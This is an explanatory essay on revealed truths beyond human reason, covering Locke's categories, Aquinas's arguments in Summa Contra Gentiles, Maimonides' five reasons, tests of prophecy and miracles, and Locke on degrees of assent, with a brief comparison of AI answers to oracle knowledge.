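# Revealed truths beyond human reason as a precedent for answers people cannot derive or understand

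## What is a revealed truth beyond reason?

A revealed truth beyond reason is a statement that believers hold to be true, that no one could have worked out, and that people have only because God or some other higher source told them. The standard examples are Christian doctrines. The Trinity is the doctrine that there is one God in three persons, the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, each wholly God and distinct from the other two. The Incarnation is the doctrine that the Son became a human being, Jesus of Nazareth, without ceasing to be God. The resurrection of the dead is the doctrine that human bodies will rise after death and live again. Philosophers and theologians have argued since late antiquity about whether a reasonable person can believe such statements and how believing them affects the mind.

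### Revelation, reason and faith

Revelation is the communication of truths to humans by God or another higher source. The word translates the Greek *apokalypsis*, "unveiling", and refers both to the act and to what it makes known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Revelation* (2020), a claim of revelation needs four elements, which the philosopher George Mavrodes expressed as "m reveals a to n by means of k". In the Jewish account of Sinai, God (m) reveals the Torah (a), the law and teaching of Judaism, to Moses (n) through speech (k). *Revelation* (2026), a reference entry from Harvard's Center for the Study of World Religions, divides the definition into two claims: that someone gained new knowledge, and that it came from a superhuman source. The first is commonplace and open to ordinary evidence, but religious traditions disagree with each other, as well as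 with unbelievers, about the second.

Mavrodes's formula fits some traditions better than others. Muslims hold that God sent the Qur'an down to Muhammad in Arabic, word for word, between 610 and 632. Hindus call the Vedas, their oldest scriptures, *shruti* ("that which was heard") because sages heard them long ago. But on one view the Vedas are eternal and have no author, so there is no revealer to be the formula's m.

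Many twentieth-century Christian theologians said that God reveals himself rather than information. The usual reply is that nobody can get to know a person without learning some truths about them, beginning with the fact that they exist. This reply seems right, and in any case the conflict between revelation and reason concerns statements, since only something true or false can follow from an argument or contradict one.

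Reason in these debates means more than logic. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the English philosopher John Locke defined it as the discovery of certain or probable truths by deduction from ideas that people get through their senses and by reflecting on their own minds. Reason in this sense includes astronomy and history as well as geometry.

Faith is a harder term because older writers used it for belief that has support, while in modern speech it often means belief without support. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), the thirteenth-century friar and theologian Thomas Aquinas sorted beliefs by what moves the mind to agree. A self-evident truth or a finished proof does this by itself. Otherwise, the will has to choose a side. A person who chooses while fearing that the other side may be right has an opinion, and a person who chooses with certainty has faith.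 Faith is therefore as firm as knowledge, although the believer sees no more of the thing believed than someone with an opinion does. The firmness comes from who is speaking. In the First Vatican Council's *Dogmatic Constitution "Dei Filius"*, Catholic bishops taught in 1870 that people believe revealed things on the authority of God, "who can neither deceive nor be deceived".

Faith in this sense is a special case of testimony, which is belief or knowledge gained from what someone says. People know their own birthdays through testimony, for example, since nobody remembers being born. An epistemic authority on a matter is a person or source whose judgement on it is reasonable to adopt in place of one's own. This authority is limited to particular matters, so a doctor is an authority on the thyroid but probably not on mortgages. Religious faith differs from ordinary testimony in who the witness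 is and in how difficult it is to establish that the witness spoke.

Theologians call a revealed truth a mystery if reason could not have discovered it and cannot prove or fully understand it even after it is revealed. Boyer (2007), in *The logic of mystery*, distinguishes this from the mystery in detective fiction, which depends on what the reader does not know and ends when the murderer is named. A religious mystery is puzzling because of what the believer has been told. The First Vatican Council said in 1870 that even after revelation a "certain mist" covers the mysteries for as long as this life lasts. In its canons *On faith and reason*, the council condemned the opinion that a well-trained mind could understand and demonstrate every dogma from natural principles.

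The Trinity is the model case of a revealed truth beyond reason. *I Believe in God the Father Almighty, Creator of Heaven and Earth*, a chapter of the Catholic catechism published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, calls the Trinity a mystery "in the strict sense". According to the chapter, the early Church took words such as "substance" and "person" from philosophy and gave them new meanings, to refer to something "infinitely beyond all that we can humanly understand". Knowing what "person" means in ordinary English is therefore not enough to know what it means in "one God in three persons".

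### Deriving, checking and grasping

Someone who receives a truth from another may be unable to derive it (reach it by their own reasoning), check it (confirm it without relying on its source) or grasp it (understand what it says and why it is so). People often have some of these abilities without the others, though this is easy to miss in cases like a mathematician's own theorem, where she can do all three.

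Suppose a teacher tells a class of eight-year-olds that the sun is about 150 million kilometres away. They roughly understand that this is a distance, like the distance to school, but much larger. They could not derive the figure themselves. To do that, eighteenth-century astronomers had to send expeditions to far-apart places on the earth, time Venus as it crossed the face of the sun, and then do a good deal of trigonometry. The children can look up the figure in an encyclopedia, which guards against a mistake by the teacher but still relies on other people's measurements.

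A patient whose doctor tells her that she has an autoimmune thyroid disease is in a different position. She could not have worked out the diagnosis herself and may only vaguely understand it, but she can check it. Another doctor can order new blood tests, and she will notice if the tablets help. She may end up with excellent reasons to believe a diagnosis that she could not explain to anyone.

People can understand, check or derive some other everyday truths without being able to do all three. A friend's account of last night's dream is easy to understand, but nobody else can check it. The combination of a safe takes a few seconds to check, but nobody could work it out by thinking alone. A pupil can divide fractions correctly by turning the second one upside down and multiplying, with no idea why the method works.

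A pupil can know that an answer is right without understanding why, and this difference matters a great deal to theologians. Locke supposes that God had revealed, ages ago, that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles. A person could believe this on the credit of the tradition, but would never be as certain of it as someone who compared the angles and saw. Locke is concerned with certainty, but a person can be certain without understanding. Someone might measure the angles of a thousand paper triangles and become sure of the sum, yet still not know why it never varies. A line through the top corner, parallel to the base, shows the reason. The angles on either side of that corner match the two angles at the base, and all three together fill a straight line. Aquinas kept the word "science" for knowledge of a conclusion through its demonstration, and he noted that one person may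 have science of a truth that another only believes.

The Christian doctrines fall in different places on this scale. Most people understand the claim that the dead will be resurrected, but nobody can derive it, and the only conclusive way to check it would be to wait. The Trinity is harder in every respect. A believer can recite the doctrine and see that "three gods" and "one God under three names" both get it wrong, which amounts to some grasp of what it says, but cannot see at all why it should be so. In implicit faith, which is a step further down the scale, a person believes a doctrine without being able to state it, by believing whatever a trusted authority teaches. Aquinas thought this was enough for the lesser contents of the Bible, such as the fact that Abraham had two sons, but not for the main articles of faith.

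Comparisons between religious faith and ordinary trust tend to overlook another difference between the schoolchild and the believer. The child's chain of testimony goes back to people who took the measurements, and she may grow up to repeat their work, but no human in the believer's chain ever worked out the mystery. Aquinas says that no one knows by demonstration the things that everyone must believe. He thought that the angels already see these truths and that believers hope to see them after death.

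Locke adds a limit on what testimony can convey. He distinguishes original revelation, which God impresses directly on one person's mind, from traditional revelation, which that person passes on to others in words. Words can only call up ideas that the hearers already have. If God gave someone the sensations that a creature on Jupiter gets from a sixth sense, that person could no more describe them to others than a sighted person can describe colour to a man blind from birth. On Locke's account, prophets may have grasped things that their followers cannot, and the followers hold only the part that could be put into shared words.

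Oracle knowledge is a wider term that covers both religious and non-religious cases. It means true answers that people get from a source of superior knowledge when they cannot derive or cannot understand those answers themselves. The name recalls places like Delphi, where Greeks put questions to the god Apollo through a priestess. The answers are true by definition, but the people who receive them may have no way to tell them from false ones, and this causes most of the problems with oracle knowledge. Writers including Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, have recently compared the answers of artificial intelligence systems with revelation, because these systems now give people correct answers that they could not have worked out and often cannot follow. People who accept such an answer do so because of the standing of its source, much as a believer accepts a doctrine, though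 the comparison doesn't require believing that the machine is divine.

### According to reason, above reason, contrary to reason

In book IV, chapter 17 of the *Essay*, Locke sorts claims by their relation to reason. A claim is according to reason if people can discover that it is true or probable by examining the ideas they get from sensation and reflection and drawing conclusions from them. His example is that one God exists. A claim is above reason, such as the resurrection of the body, if people cannot derive its truth or probability in that way. A claim is contrary to reason if it is inconsistent with people's clear and distinct ideas, as Locke thinks the existence of more than one God is.

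Locke does not argue for his classifications at that point, and many people would dispute them. Anyone who finds the usual proofs of God's existence weak will want to move "one God exists" out of the "according to reason" category. Polytheists will deny that their belief contradicts anything. The classification depends on what reason can establish, so people who disagree about that will sort the same claims differently, even if they accept the same categories.

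A truth above reason can also be easy to understand, though people often take "above reason" to mean "incomprehensible". Locke's other example of a claim above reason is that some of the angels rebelled against God and lost their first happy state. No inquiry could have discovered this, but the claim itself is easy to understand. The angels' revolt is therefore above reason but not much of a mystery in the sense used by the bishops of 1870, while the Trinity is both.

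Locke also notices that the phrase "above reason" is ambiguous. A claim may be above probability, so that we cannot judge by reason whether it is likely, or only above certainty, so that we can judge its likelihood but cannot be sure. In the second case, he allows a clear revelation to decide the question even against the odds, because the testimony of God, who cannot err, outweighs a guess. He does not allow revelation to overturn what a person plainly knows, and he says we must use reason to judge whether God revealed the claim. Most defenders of the Trinity need the distinction between what is above reason and what is contrary to it. They can admit that people cannot arrive at the doctrine by reason, but they cannot admit that reason refutes it unless they are prepared to say that faith may defy reason.

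### Who argued about it

Augustine (354–430), a bishop in Roman North Africa, told Christians to believe so that they might understand, and Anselm repeated the advice in the eleventh century. In the thirteenth, Aquinas divided truths about God into those that reason can reach and those that it cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Protestant reformers of the sixteenth century held that the fall of humanity had corrupted the intellect, so that people could grasp Christian truth only by faith. Locke, by contrast, made reason the judge of any claimed revelation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Faith*, the nineteenth-century Danish writer Søren Kierkegaard put faith first even to the point where it becomes irrational. This is an extreme form of fideism, the view that religious belief does not depend on reason or may go against it. The Catholic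 bishops at the First Vatican Council in 1870 held that faith is above reason but never truly conflicts with it. In the twentieth century, the logical positivists, philosophers who held that every meaningful statement is open to rational examination, denied that faith had a domain outside reason, while the Swiss theologian Karl Barth relied entirely on God's revelation in Christ. More recently, the American philosophers William Alston and Alvin Plantinga have argued that belief in God can be justified without an argument.

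Jews, Muslims and Buddhists have had their own versions of the dispute. According to the Center for the Study of World Religions, the rabbis came to treat inspired study of the Torah as the successor to direct prophecy, so they had to ask how far human argument may settle what God's law means. Muslim scholars have long disagreed over *taqlid*, accepting a teaching on another's authority without knowing the proof. Buddhists reject the revealed authority of the Vedas and trace their teaching to Siddhartha Gautama, the Buddha, who reached awakening by his own reflection. They have still had to decide how much a disciple should take on the Buddha's word and how much to test. *Revelation in the Reflections of Reason* (2006) argues that it is "not wholly improper" to call Buddhism revealed, because the Buddha had access to a realm beyond the senses and told his disciples what he found there.

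## Why would people be told what they cannot work out?

The idea that God tells people things faces two opposite objections. If people could have found a truth for themselves, God had no need to tell them. If they could not, telling them seems to do little good, because they will not understand it. Aquinas answered both in chapters 3 to 5 of the first book of *Summa Contra Gentiles*.

An old tradition holds that Aquinas wrote the *Summa contra Gentiles* for friars who preached to Muslims and Jews in Spain. Te Velde, in *Natural Reason in the Summa contra Gentiles*, thinks the story is probably pious legend. It comes from a chronicle of 1313, and Aquinas shows little familiarity with the beliefs of the people the friars were supposed to convert. On te Velde's reading, he wrote for Christians, because the claims of Greek and Islamic philosophy threatened their confidence in their own beliefs.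 If so, the chapters have less to prove, since a worried believer may only need to hear that the faith is not absurd, while an outsider needs a reason to adopt it.

### Two classes of truth about God

Aquinas divides what Christians profess about God into two classes. Natural reason can reach some truths, such as that God exists and that there is only one God, and he says philosophers have proved these. Other truths, such as that God is three and one, wholly surpass reason. Elsewhere Aquinas calls the first class the preambles of the faith and the second its mysteries or articles, and Freddoso uses these names in *The Necessity for Revelation*.

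It is not obvious what "surpass" means here. The University of Notre Dame's *Lectures on St. Thomas Aquinas, Summa Contra Gentiles I* list four things people might be unable to do with such a truth: entertain it at all, comprehend it systematically, prove it, or give a compelling argument for it. The lecturer suspects that Aquinas has something as strong as the first in mind. That seems too strong, since nobody can believe a statement without entertaining it, and Aquinas wants people to believe in the Trinity. His arguments fit the second and third better, because they concern truths that people can state but can neither derive nor fully grasp.

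### Why some truths are out of reach

Aquinas's first argument that such truths exist starts from Aristotle's account of proof, in which a proof about a thing begins from its essence, or what the thing is. For example, a triangle's angles add up to two right angles because of what a triangle is. People therefore know a thing's properties only as far as they understand its essence. According to Aquinas, if someone fully understood the essence of a triangle or a stone, no truth about it would be beyond their reason.

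People do not understand God's essence in this way, because human knowledge in this life begins with the senses. Nobody can see God, so people can only infer things about him from what he made. Puppies are a fairly good guide to what their mother is, because they are the same kind of animal. But the world is not the same kind of thing as God, and it falls far short of his power. From the world, people can work out that there is a first cause and a few things that must be true of any first cause, but not what God is in himself or any truth that depends on it. Freddoso adds that nothing we know about the created universe gives us a reason to think there are three persons in God.

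Someone who does not believe in God can still accept this argument in a conditional form. If the world has a cause much greater than itself, and people know that cause only through the world, it would be surprising if they could work out everything about it. The most disputable premise is that people know the cause only through the world. René Descartes, for example, held in the seventeenth century that people are born with an idea of God.

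Aquinas also argues from everyday ignorance. People do not know many of the properties of things they can see and touch, so they can hardly expect to know everything about God. Freddoso thinks this is as convincing today as it was in the thirteenth century, despite the progress of science. It seems to me the weakest of these arguments, because people may be able to find out things they do not yet know. Nobody in 1260 knew why a compass needle points north, but people later worked it out.

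Aquinas ends by comparing the human intellect, as Aristotle did, to the eye of an animal dazzled by the sun. The animal is a bat in the Latin text that Kurlavičiūtė (2024), in *Viduramžių filosofijos tekstai*, prints for philosophy students in Vilnius, and an owl in the English beside it. Either way, the animal is dazzled because its eyes are weak. Aquinas thinks that God is in himself the clearest thing there is to know, but that human minds are too weak to grasp him.

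### The ladder of intellects

The other main argument compares minds of different strengths. A person with a better mind understands many things that someone with a weaker one cannot grasp at all. Aquinas gives the example of a peasant who cannot follow the subtleties of philosophy. An angel's intellect is further above the best philosopher's than the philosopher's is above the peasant's, because the philosopher and the peasant belong to the same species. An angel learns about God from its own nature, which is a much nobler effect of God than stones or even human souls. But that nature still falls short of its cause, so an angel cannot naturally know what God is. Only God's intellect is equal to God's essence, so only God understands everything about God.

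Aquinas concludes from this ladder that a man would be a "most insane fool" to declare a philosopher's statements false because he could not understand them. He would be much more foolish to suspect that something God has revealed through his angels is false just because reason cannot investigate it.

The rule is sound but limited. Most people cannot follow the proofs of modern mathematics, and this gives them no reason to think the theorems are either false or true. Suppose that two strangers, a philosopher and a swindler who has picked up some long words, come to the peasant's village and contradict each other. The peasant cannot follow either of them. He would be foolish to call the philosopher's statements false because he cannot understand them, but sensible to ask how he can tell which man is the philosopher, and the ladder does not help him with that. The ladder shows that there are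 truths people cannot reach, but not that the Trinity, or any other particular doctrine, is one of them.

At the end of chapter 3, Aquinas concludes only that people should not *immediately* reject a statement about God as false because reason cannot investigate it. He faults the Manicheans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, for doing this. In chapter 6 he uses miracles and other signs to connect Christian doctrine in particular with God.

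The peasant is also a slightly weak example of a mind that cannot reach a truth. He may be unable to follow philosophy only because nobody taught him any, and his daughter might do well at it with ten years of schooling. Aquinas would answer that some people lack the capacity however long they study, but a comparison between species makes the point more safely. A dog can learn when its owner usually comes home, but no amount of training will teach it what a calendar is. There is no obvious reason why humans should be the one species able to understand everything, whether or not angels exist.

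### Why reveal what people could have found out?

Chapter 4 deals with the truths that reason can reach. Aquinas says that three bad consequences would have followed if God had left these to reason alone.

Few people would know anything about God if they had to work it out by reason. Some people have no aptitude for study, others have households to run, and others are lazy. The study also takes a long time, because nearly all of philosophy leads up to the knowledge of God, and metaphysics, which deals with divine things, comes last. God gave everyone a natural appetite for knowledge, but few have enough of it for such long study.

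Those few would also need a long time, because the truths are deep, students must learn a great deal first, and young people's passions make them unfit for the subject.

Even then, they would get some of it wrong. Human judgement is weak, and images from the senses confuse it. Many people cannot tell how strong a proof is, so they would go on doubting things that philosophers had proved, especially when they saw men reputed to be wise teaching different things. People also sometimes mistake a merely plausible argument for a proof, and so accept a falsehood along with the truths.

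Aquinas makes the same three points in a single sentence of his later and better-known *Summa Theologiae*, then adds that a person's whole salvation depends on knowing the truth about God. This premise makes revealing the truths that reason can reach more than a convenience, because most people would be lost if God had left them to philosophy.

The people of a fishing village are in much the same position with tides. Someone with enough astronomy and mathematics could work out the times of high water, but hardly anyone in the village knows enough, learning would take years, and a few learners would make mistakes. The boats are going out tomorrow, so the fishermen use a printed table. Nobody thinks less of them for this, and a fisherman who later learns the astronomy has lost nothing by using the table in the meantime. According to Freddoso, almost every Christian holds even the preambles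 in this way, on faith. The University of Notre Dame lectures call this proper and even praiseworthy, though intellectually inferior to seeing for oneself that the preambles are true.

The fishermen, however, can check the table against the harbour wall every day, and believers have no check as simple. This matters most for the third consequence. Aquinas says revelation lets everyone share in the knowledge of God without doubt or error. But he was arguing against people who accepted a different revelation, or who read the same one differently. An ordinary person who hears a priest, a rabbi and an imam disagree is no better off than one who hears three philosophers disagree. Revelation removes errors only for someone who can tell which revelation is genuine and what it means. The first two consequences do not have this problem, since accepting an answer is faster than working it out, and far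 more people can do it.

### Maimonides' five reasons

In *Super Boetium de Trinitate*, an earlier commentary on the sixth-century philosopher Boethius, Aquinas gives five reasons why people need faith even for truths that reason can reach. He credits them to "Rabbi Moses", the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher and legal scholar Moses Maimonides. The reasons are that the subject is deep and subtle, that the human intellect is weak at first and reaches its full strength only at the end, that a person has to learn almost all the sciences beforehand, that many people do not have the constitution for it, and that people are busy.

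In *Guide for the Perplexed* (1904 translation), Maimonides had used the five reasons for a different purpose, to explain why teaching should not begin with metaphysics and why teachers should keep the subject from the multitude. He compares wisdom to the sea, where a swimmer can bring up pearls and anyone else will drown. He says that if you woke the simplest person and asked whether he would like to know what the heavens are, how the world came to be and what the soul is, he would certainly say yes. But he would refuse to leave his usual business for a week to learn it, and would be content with misleading notions. Serious students have to go through logic, mathematics and physics in order, and some of them die before they finish. Maimonides also thinks young men are too hot-blooded for the subject, and that even a man with every gift loses his appetite for study if he is too busy providing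 for a wife and children.

Maimonides concludes from these facts that only a privileged few should study metaphysics, and that a beginner should avoid it as a small child avoids solid food. Aquinas concludes from them that God has given everybody the answers. These conclusions are compatible, because Maimonides is discussing who should do the reasoning, and Aquinas who should have the results. Maimonides also says, under his third reason, that without tradition most people would die without knowing whether there was a God. Masroor, in *Part 1, Chapter 35*, a summary of the next chapter of the *Guide*, reports that Maimonides thought some results, including that God has no body, were so important that even ordinary people should learn them on simple authority.

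None of the five reasons explains why God would reveal the Trinity, because they concern truths that at least a few people can work out with enough time and talent. Aquinas thinks nobody can work out the Trinity in this life. He compares believing truths like this one to studying any other science, where a learner begins by believing certain things and comes to understand them later. On his account, Christians will fully understand the Trinity in the life to come.

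### What truths beyond reason are for

In chapter 5, Aquinas takes up the second complaint. According to this complaint, God provides for each thing according to its nature, so it seems wrong for him to ask human beings to believe what their reason is not equipped to investigate. Aquinas replies that such belief has four benefits. *Of God and His Creatures*, an abridged English version, lists only three because it leaves out the second.

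The first benefit is that people come to desire the good God intends for them. People cannot strive for something they don't know of, and this good is greater than any they can experience in this life, so they have to hear about something above their reason before they can seek it. This is Aquinas's main argument in *Summa Theologiae*, where he says that people must know their end before they can direct their thoughts and actions to it.

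This is a good argument for revealing something like the resurrection of the dead. A man will not save up for a passage to a country he has never heard of, but even a muddled letter from a cousin who lives there may be enough to start him saving. It is less clear how revealing the Trinity would motivate people. Aquinas could say that the good they are meant to seek is to see God, so anything they learn about God is knowledge of that good.

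Aquinas also says that only Christianity promises eternal goods, and that the law of Moses, which promised earthly ones, therefore contained few truths above reason. But Jews of his time also hoped for eternal life. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Placing Boundaries on Knowledge*, a lecture from a Jewish religious college, Maimonides gave the masses a minimum of true beliefs so that they could earn life in the World to Come. He thus connected belief with eternal life much as Aquinas did, but without any doctrine like the Trinity.

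The second benefit is a truer idea of God. People know God truly only when they believe that he is above anything they can think about him, and hearing things about him that surpass their reason strengthens this belief. Te Velde finds this argument very interesting and difficult to understand. He takes Aquinas to mean that the mysteries show people what having an idea of God amounts to, rather than giving them new information. If so, the content of the mysteries hardly matters. "God is four and one" would show people the limits of their reason just as well as "God is three and one" does. Aquinas had also already argued, two chapters earlier and without relying on revelation, that God is beyond human comprehension, so the mysteries can only reinforce that conclusion.

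The third benefit is a check on presumption, which Aquinas calls the mother of error. Some people think so highly of their own minds that they take whatever seems true to them as true and everything else as false. If God gives them a truth that completely surpasses their intellect, they may learn to inquire more modestly. This is plausible, but the same objection applies, because any baffling truth would have the same effect. People can also become presumptuous by believing that their opinions come from God, and this kind of presumption is probably harder to correct.

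Aquinas supports the fourth benefit with Aristotle's reply to a certain Simonides, who had advised people to think about human things and leave divine things alone. Aristotle answered that people should reach for what is immortal and divine as far as they can. He also said that people love the little they know about higher beings more than all they know about lower ones, and that a merely plausible answer to a question about the heavens gives the hearer intense joy. Aquinas infers that even very imperfect knowledge of the noblest things brings the soul great perfection, and that people gain this perfection by holding truths above reason "at least by faith".

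### Whether a half-grasped truth can perfect anyone

In ordinary life, a half-understood truth does not seem to be worth much. A student who can recite an equation from quantum mechanics without understanding it has gained little, and she may well envy a friend who properly understands how a bicycle works.

In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that sacred doctrine seems less noble than other sciences because people can doubt the articles of faith but not the principles of those sciences. He answers that one science is nobler than another if it is more certain or has a worthier subject, and that sacred doctrine is superior in both respects. It is more certain because it rests on God's knowledge, which cannot err, while human reason can. He attributes people's doubts to the weakness of their minds, which he compares to an owl dazzled by the sun. He adds that the "slenderest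 knowledge" of the highest things is more desirable than the most certain knowledge of lesser ones.

This ranking depends on a view about what minds are for. To perfect something, in Aquinas's sense, is to bring it closer to its proper end. In *The Summa Against the Gentiles*, a selection from the same work in a modern translation, Aquinas argues that people naturally want to know the causes of what they see and keep inquiring until they reach the first cause, which is God. He concludes that knowing God is the end of every mind. If this is right, knowing a little about God gives a person a small part of what the mind is for, which knowing everything about bicycles would not.

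Not everybody will accept that all inquiry aims at one thing. A botanist who finds out why leaves turn red in autumn may be satisfied and never feel that a first cause is missing. Even if Aquinas is right about this, his conclusion has at least three difficulties.

Aristotle was talking about things people find out. He thought that a little knowledge of the stars, gained by looking and reasoning, was worth having. Aquinas needs the same to be true of something people believe without seeing why it is true. Yet Freddoso explains that even for Aquinas, faith does not "bring the intellect to rest" and is, other things being equal, inferior to evident knowledge. Holding a doctrine firmly does not help believers understand it.

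Aristotle was also more even-handed than the quotation suggests. The remark about higher beings comes from a passage in his work on animals that encourages people to study them. He compares slight knowledge of the heavens to a glimpse of someone we love, which pleases us more than a good look at other things. Aquinas used this part of the comparison, but Aristotle goes on to say that we know plants and animals better and more certainly because we live among them, and that this partly makes up for their lower rank.

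The second difficulty comes from Maimonides. Yeshivat Har Etzion explains his view with the formula for solving quadratic equations. Most people think a student who has the formula can forget its proof, because the formula works just as well without it. For Maimonides, philosophical knowledge is different, because the proof is part of what there is to know. People who hear that God exists but do not know the proofs have only a partial and defective knowledge of it. No human being has a proof of the Trinity, so by this standard everyone's knowledge of it is defective in this life. Maimonides saw some value in defective knowledge, since he gave the masses a short list of true beliefs. But he valued it because it was the best they could manage, and it is hard to imagine him saying that it brought them great perfection.

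The third difficulty is that a slight grasp of a doctrine can perfect someone only if the doctrine is true. If God is not three and one, people who have contemplated the Trinity all their lives are no closer to the proper end of their minds, however much joy it gave them. Much the same is true of the other benefits, except perhaps the check on presumption. The four arguments explain why God would reveal such truths if he meant human beings to live with him for ever, but they give no reason to think that he has done so, and they cannot settle anyone's doubts about the Trinity.

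Aquinas's best defence is probably that believers have only made a start. He thinks people must begin to grasp divine truths by faith in this life because they hope to know them fully in the next. The value of a beginning depends partly on what comes afterwards. A child who has learned six letters of the alphabet cannot read yet, and she has not gained much unless the lessons continue. So the claim that a half-grasped truth perfects the soul depends heavily on the promise that the believer will one day grasp it fully, and Christians accept that promise on faith too.

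## How can it be reasonable to accept what cannot be checked?

Believers still need a reason, beyond Aquinas's arguments, to think that God has spoken, and they cannot test a doctrine like the Trinity for themselves. The usual answer in several religions is to test the source instead. People do the same in ordinary life. A woman who takes her car to a garage may not know whether the gearbox needs replacing, but she can ask her neighbours whether the mechanic has ever cheated them.

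Her method is weak against a clever cheat. He would fix headlights properly, because any customer can see whether they work, and cheat on gearboxes, which customers can't easily check.

### Predictions that fail and predictions that come true

In chapter 18 of Deuteronomy, the fifth book of the Torah, Moses gives the Israelites a sign for recognising a message that God has not sent. If a prophet foretells something in God's name and it does not happen, the message did not come from God.

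Passing this test does not prove that someone is a true prophet. A man who correctly predicts rain on Tuesday may be a prophet, a good judge of clouds or a lucky guesser. The test can also take too long to be useful. In the book of Jeremiah, the prophet Hananiah announces that God will break the power of Babylon within two years, while Jeremiah tells the people to go on submitting to it. They have to choose between the two men at once, but they may have to wait two years to find out whether Hananiah is right. But Jeremiah also foretells that Hananiah will die within the year, and he does. Anyone who sees that prediction come true has some reason to trust what Jeremiah says about Babylon before they can check it.

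Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. They repent and God spares them, so the prediction fails even though God had sent Jonah. Readers who accept both this story and the rule that a true prophet's predictions come true have to treat threats as conditional. That is reasonable, but it means a false prophet can always excuse a failed threat by saying that people repented.

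In Deuteronomy 13, Moses considers a prophet whose sign comes true and who then invites the people to worship other gods. Moses tells them not to listen, because God is testing whether they love him, and to put the prophet to death. The correct prediction gives them no reason to follow the prophet, because his message contradicts what God has already told them.

Only people who already accept a revelation can use this second rule. The Israelites could check a new prophet against what they had heard at Sinai, but the rule cannot help someone decide whether to believe the revelation at Sinai. It also favours whichever revelation came first. A Jew who heard early Christians worship Jesus as God could reasonably have rejected their teaching under Deuteronomy 13, whatever miracles they reported.

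### Miracles and the spread of the faith

Aquinas argues in chapter 6 of the first book of *Summa Contra Gentiles* that Christians are not frivolous to believe things above reason, because God has given visible proof that the message is his. In the translation *Of God and His Creatures*, the proofs include wonderful cures, the raising of the dead, and simple people who instantly gained wisdom and eloquence.

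Aquinas is even more impressed by the spread of Christianity. A huge number of people, educated and uneducated, accepted it while they were being persecuted, though nobody forced them with weapons or promised them pleasure. They had to believe doctrines beyond all human understanding, restrain their appetites and despise wealth. The prophets had foretold all this. Aquinas thinks the conversion of the world is such a certain sign of the early miracles that God does not need to repeat them. He adds that it would have been the most wonderful miracle of all if simple, low-born men had persuaded the world of such difficult things without miracles.

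Aquinas assumes that ordinary causes would not have led people to accept such a religion. The sociologist Rodney Stark questioned this in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He estimated that if there were 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and their number grew by 40 per cent every ten years, there would have been about 34 million by 350, more than half the population of the Roman Empire. The Mormon Church grew at close to that rate for about a century, and it also faced persecution and made heavy demands on its members. Aquinas would have to accept its growth as a sign too, or admit that a demanding religion can spread under persecution without being true.

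He did try to show that at least one rival lacked the signs. According to the University of Notre Dame lectures, he objected that Muhammad was a violent man who spread his religion by force of arms, and that his doctrine contained nothing that a person of modest intelligence could not discover. The claim about force is one-sided. Traders and preachers did much to bring Islam to Southeast Asia, and Charlemagne converted the Saxons to Christianity by war. The objection to the doctrine is stranger, because it implies that a religion is more credible if its teachings are harder to work out. A revelation from God might well contain such teachings, but confused human thinking might also produce them.

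### Demons who tell the truth

Aquinas recognized that a source can know more than people do without being good. In *The Cause of Prophecy*, part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that demons can inspire prophets in a limited sense. Demons are fallen angels, whose intellects rank above human intellects, so they naturally know many things that people do not, and they can pass these on through visions or audible speech.

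Aquinas holds that only God knows future events as they are in themselves. Demons can foresee events only from their causes, as a doctor foresees a patient's death, though they know far more causes than a doctor does. Such forecasts can be wrong, while true prophecy is infallible and may concern any event.

Aquinas distinguishes divine from demonic prophecy by quoting a saying he attributes to John Chrysostom, a fourth-century preacher: the devil sometimes announces what is false, but the Holy Spirit never does. He then quotes the test in Deuteronomy 18. Both the saying and the test can only disprove a prophet's claim to speak for God. One false prediction would be enough to do that, but any number of true ones could come from a demon that had not yet made a mistake or told a lie.

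Aquinas also thinks that demons tell the truth on purpose. He says that no teaching is entirely false, and that the truths in a demon's teaching make it acceptable, because the appearance of truth leads people into error just as the appearance of good draws them to bad things. So a listener who grows more confident with each correct answer from a demon is doing what the demon wants.

The prophet's character does not settle the matter either. In the same work, Aquinas argues that God can give prophecy to people without love or grace, since he gives it for the benefit of others. Aquinas gives the example of Balaam, a diviner in the book of Numbers, who was a prophet of demons but also spoke truly for God. He says God sometimes uses such people because a truth is more believable when even its enemies testify to it.

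Aquinas considers the objection that a sign proves nothing if it can accompany opposite things equally well. He replies that divine and demonic prophecy differ in their signs. This is the right reply, but it works only if listeners can tell the signs apart. On matters they cannot check, a demon's falsehoods would look exactly like mysteries.

### How sure a believer can be

Locke made reason the judge of any claimed revelation. He concluded that people's confidence in a revealed message should not exceed the strength of their evidence that God sent it and that they have understood it correctly. If someone is 90 per cent sure that God inspired a passage and 90 per cent sure of its meaning, she can be only about 81 per cent sure that God has told her what she thinks he has.

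Locke uses Noah's flood to show that each step between an event and a reader weakens the evidence. Noah saw the water, but a later reader has only a book's report of it, and he is less sure that Moses wrote the book under inspiration than he would be if he had watched Moses write it.

His rule needs a small correction, because a claim presented as revelation may be true even if nobody revealed it. Suppose a man receives a letter saying that his aunt has sold her house, and he is 70 per cent sure that the letter is genuine. He can be slightly more than 70 per cent sure about the sale, because his aunt might have sold the house even if someone forged the letter. The correction matters for claims that have some support of their own, such as the existence of God. It makes very little difference for the Trinity, since people have hardly any reason to believe that doctrine except that God revealed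 it.

Locke's rule conflicts with Aquinas's view that faith is as firm as knowledge. In *Of the Degrees of Assent*, another chapter of the *Essay*, Locke holds that people should regulate their assent by the grounds of probability. He thought anyone who believes a thing more firmly than the proofs warrant must do so for some reason other than love of truth. On this view, someone with fairly good evidence for Christianity should be only fairly sure of it, but most Christians have meant something firmer by faith. The bishops of the First Vatican Council taught that miracles and prophecies are most certain signs of revelation, suited to everyone's understanding. If they were right, Locke's rule would allow a firm faith, so the dispute depends largely on how good the signs are as evidence.

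### Feeling certain

Some people thought they needed no signs, because they could feel God speaking to them. Locke called this "enthusiasm", which then meant a false belief in one's own inspiration. According to Boespflug and Pasnau in *Locke on Enthusiasm*, he rarely added chapters to the *Essay*, but the fourth edition of 1700 had two new ones, including one on enthusiasm, and both try to explain why people misunderstand the world so badly.

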